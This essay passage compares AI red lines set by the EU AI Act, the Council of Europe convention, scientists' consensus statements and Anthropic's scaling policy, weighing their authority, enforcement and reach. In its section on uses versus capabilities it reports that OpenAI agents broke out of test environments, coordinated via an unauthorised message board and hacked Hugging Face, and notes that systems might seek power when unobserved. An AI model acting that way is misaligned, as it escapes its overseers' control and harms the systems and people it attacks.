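| Large firm, turnover €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |
| Small firm, turnover €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |

The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit on fines to "small mid-caps" (companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category), except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros could therefore still be fined 35 million euros for a prohibited practice. For the small firm in the table, an order to withdraw its product could matter more than the fine.

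Fines may not deter the police at all, since each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. This especially weakens the ban on live facial recognition, which is aimed mainly at public authorities.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, published about a year after the first bans took effect, found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. This is poor evidence that companies were complying, because many countries had not yet set up their authorities. Several websites have reported fines for prohibited practices, but no official source confirms them.

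### Do the conditions and exceptions hollow out the bans?

Critics can argue that Article 5 forbids much less than its headings suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, notes that the ban on crime prediction is not total and has a high threshold for when it applies. Police can still use software to help assess whether a person will reoffend, provided the assessment already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. In its guidelines, the Commission also favours a narrow reading of all the bans, because breaches interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

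According to the guidelines, most systems that fall under an exception to a ban are high-risk, so they must meet the requirements for that tier. Other EU laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply and may forbid a practice that Article 5 allows.

The reply is convincing for live facial recognition, which police cannot use without a national law and, except in emergencies, prior authorisation. It is less convincing for the other bans, because the high-risk rules for uses such as crime prediction and emotion recognition do not apply until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys crime prediction software in 2026 could therefore use it for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply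 to it.

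## Do limits made by governments have more authority and reach than those of scientists or developers?

Voters can replace the elected politicians who chose the exceptions and delays in the AI Act, but they cannot vote out a group of scientists or the board of an AI company. This gives laws an obvious claim to greater authority, though authority also depends on whether a rule works.

Legitimacy gives people reason to accept a rule, and political scientists distinguish two kinds. A rule has input legitimacy if the people who live under it consented to the rule-makers and can hold them to account. It has output legitimacy if it brings good results, such as preventing the harm it targets. A rule can have one without the other, as when a parliament passes a ban that nobody enforces or an unelected company adopts a safeguard that prevents a disaster.

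### Red lines proposed by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists from China and Western countries. A 2024 meeting in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help. Others concern systems that seek undue power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

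The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. But the statement imposed no duty on the officials or any company.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to turn such proposals into a binding international agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the call at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state and winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes. The campaign does not endorse particular red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them in talks.

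That deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments do not appear to have agreed on any red lines. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But on 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, Euronews reports in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

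The campaign's plan was more modest than its headline demand. It hoped for a UN resolution or ministerial statement by the end of 2026 that would open the way to treaty negotiations. A finished global agreement within fifteen months was never likely, since the Council of Europe's convention took almost two years to negotiate and still isn't in force.

### Limits that a developer sets for itself

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its safety policy as a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company oversight body that can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic must publish each new version and list the changes. It has issued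 nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

Many of the revisions were minor, but the February 2026 rewrite removed a central commitment. Anthropic had promised to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The company argues that if one careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

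The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many of its commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewritten policy, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so. This fairly answers the charge of a broken promise, but it also confirms that the policy never bound the company as a law would. The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, preferred that Anthropic be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it wouldn't keep, but feared that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

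A recent case shows how much discretion the author of such a policy has. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July the company had rewritten this test. The threshold now counts as met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if three conditions hold together:

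- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.
- A continuation of the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders can't fully check this judgment because Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts.

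The threshold triggers safeguards but is not a red line, because meeting it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy sets out plans for closer logging of AI development, ambitious security research and tests of whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. The company promises to delay development as needed in only two situations: if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. It says it may also pause in other cases.

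### The limits compared

| | AI Act, Article 5 | The convention | Scientists' red lines | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Parliament and Council | Governments negotiate the text; each state chooses whether to join | Scientists and other signatories | The company's board |
| Whom it binds | Providers and deployers in the EU, and foreign firms that sell there | Parties, once it is in force | Nobody | Anthropic, by its own promise |
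| Who can change it | Parliament and Council | The parties, all of which must accept an amendment | Its authors | The board |
| Cost of a breach | Up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, and withdrawal of the product | No fine; pressure from other parties | Criticism | Criticism and lost trust; no penalty under the policy itself |
| Speed | Almost four years from proposal to first bans; under a year from the Grok scandal to the two newest | Under two years to negotiate; not in force more than two years after opening | One meeting for the Beijing list | Five versions in five months |
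| Subject | Ten practices, mostly uses that harm people's rights | AI activities that affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour | Catastrophic risks, such as weapons and sabotage |

The clearest difference between a law and a company policy is who can change the rule. A company accused of breaching Article 5 cannot rewrite it, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own thresholds in the same year that it decides whether it has met them. Anthropic publishes its reasons, and the July revision may well have improved the test, but it still both writes the rule and judges its own compliance.

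### Votes, observers and lobbyists

Both laws go some way to meeting the standard of consent, because the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, approved all the main texts by large majorities. It passed the original AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Two years later it backed the convention by 455 to 101, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reports. It approved the Digital Omnibus by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*.

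Some of these votes carry more weight than others. Members could only accept or reject the convention, which governments had finished in 2024, so they could not remove a carve-out. The Omnibus combined two new bans with a delay to the high-risk rules, so the tally does not show how many members would have supported either part alone, and more than a quarter of those who took part abstained. Of the two members who steered it through Parliament, Arba Kokalari celebrated "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while Michael McNamara was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban on nudification apps. The original eight bans have the strongest mandate, since Parliament could amend the Act during the negotiations and then passed it with about 85 per cent of the votes cast, counting abstentions.

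The convention's negotiations were less open than the official account suggests. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. But in January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States had secured the exclusion of non-governmental organisations from the group that drafted the text. Both accounts can be true, because an observer can attend plenary meetings and submit comments without attending the meetings where states settle the wording. The observers had no vote, and civil society groups lost the argument over the exemptions they cared about most.

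Industry also had influence. *TIME* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, in particular to keep general-purpose systems from automatically counting as high-risk. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause major parts of the Act for two years. The Omnibus later postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses by sixteen months, which gave the companies much of what they wanted. Parliament said it did this because the necessary standards and support measures were not ready, so the sequence does not prove that the companies caused the delay.

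Neither the companies nor the delays removed any of the original bans, so the claim to democratic authority is strongest for Article 5. It is weaker for the convention, because governments drafted it largely among themselves and only one parliament's approval has so far led to a ratification.

### How far each limit reaches

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to some whose systems produce output that people use there. A Chinese company that sells French schools software to read pupils' emotions violates Article 5, just as a French company would. If it sells the software only in China, Article 5 does not apply. A foreign company can leave a prohibited feature out of its European product and include it in the versions it sells elsewhere.

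Once in force, the convention will bind only its parties. The Council of Europe opened the talks to non-European states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation. China did not take part, so it could join only later and by invitation. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it.

The Trump administration has since taken a different course. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and criticised the burden that European digital laws place on American companies. The administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council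 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

These objections raise a real question of consent, because American voters do not elect the European Parliament. But every country sets conditions for products sold on its own market, and a company that dislikes the EU's conditions can stay out. The argument is weak against Article 5, which leaves Americans free to decide what companies may sell in the United States, though it is stronger against a global regime that companies could not avoid.

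Scientists have gained support for AI limits in places where the two laws have none. Professors at Tsinghua University, the Chinese developer Z.ai and OpenAI's chief scientist have all signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Their agreement suggests that some limits could be acceptable in both China and the United States, but neither government has to act on the call.

### Bans on uses and limits on capabilities

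The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines for harmful uses of AI by people from red lines for harmful behaviour by AI systems themselves. Article 5 mostly covers harmful uses, such as a landlord using social scores or an employer monitoring workers' emotions. The scientists' lists also cover what a system might do, or be able to do, without anyone asking it to.

In July 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of the UN scientific panel's account. The World Economic Forum lists breaking into computer systems among its examples of behavioural red lines, but it is not one of the ten practices prohibited by Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The Act's ban on manipulation would apply only if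 the agents had distorted people's decisions in a way that caused significant harm.

The AI Act instead covers such risks in its rules on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's recitals mention models that copy themselves, help with weapons or have offensive cyber capabilities. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, well below the maximum for prohibited practices.

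Companies can use a 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company writes its own safety framework and defines the level of risk it will accept, under the AI Office's supervision. A model with dangerous capabilities can therefore be legal if the company has reduced the risk enough. In the EU, self-replication is a risk that providers must manage, whereas the prohibited forms of social scoring are illegal however carefully a company carries them out.

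In practice, legislators can define a use such as social scoring by its effects on a person, but to ban a capability they would need a reliable test for it. Anthropic admits that its own threshold for AI-accelerated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". A criminal or administrative penalty for crossing such an uncertain threshold would be hard to defend in court.

The difficulty is greater for some capabilities than for others. For sexual deepfakes, Article 5(1a) already makes a provider's liability depend on what its system foreseeably produces. Parliament and the Council could write a similar test for instructions on building biological weapons, since an authority could check what a model produces on request. A test for power-seeking would be much harder to write, because a system might seek power only in unusual circumstances or when it is not being observed.

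### The case for each source, and for combining them

The best argument for governments is that they can compel a company that never agreed to a limit. Scientists can only persuade it, and a developer's policy doesn't bind its competitors. This power matters most when restraint would hurt a company's business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow improvements in AI capabilities. Two months later METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani report. If even a company that wants a slowdown won't slow down alone, a common rule is the obvious remedy. Article 5 has not yet been shown to provide good results as well as consent, because no authority is known to have enforced it.

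Developers can act faster than a parliament, see evidence that nobody outside the company has, and set limits where the law has none. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic would not drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and on weapons that work without human control from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Neither the convention nor the AI Act would have applied, because both exclude military uses. But the department could look for another supplier, and a private company had decided a matter of great public importance. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, complained in September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI.

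Scientists often identify dangers before legislators do, and they can cooperate across political divides. They have a weaker claim to public consent than governments do, but this matters less because they are asking governments to make the rules. Some work for AI developers, so not all of them are disinterested.

Several of the proposals already combine these strengths. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Countries could then make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. Anthropic also argues in its policy that third parties should eventually judge whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. The Global Call adds an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy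 Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models partly combine the roles of scientists, developers and governments. Scientists identified many of the risks, developers write the safety frameworks, and the AI Office can demand changes and impose fines. However, developers propose how much risk is acceptable. To turn one of the scientists' limits into a red line, Parliament and the Council would have to set that level themselves. Even then, the limit would not bind a company that trained and used its models entirely outside Europe.
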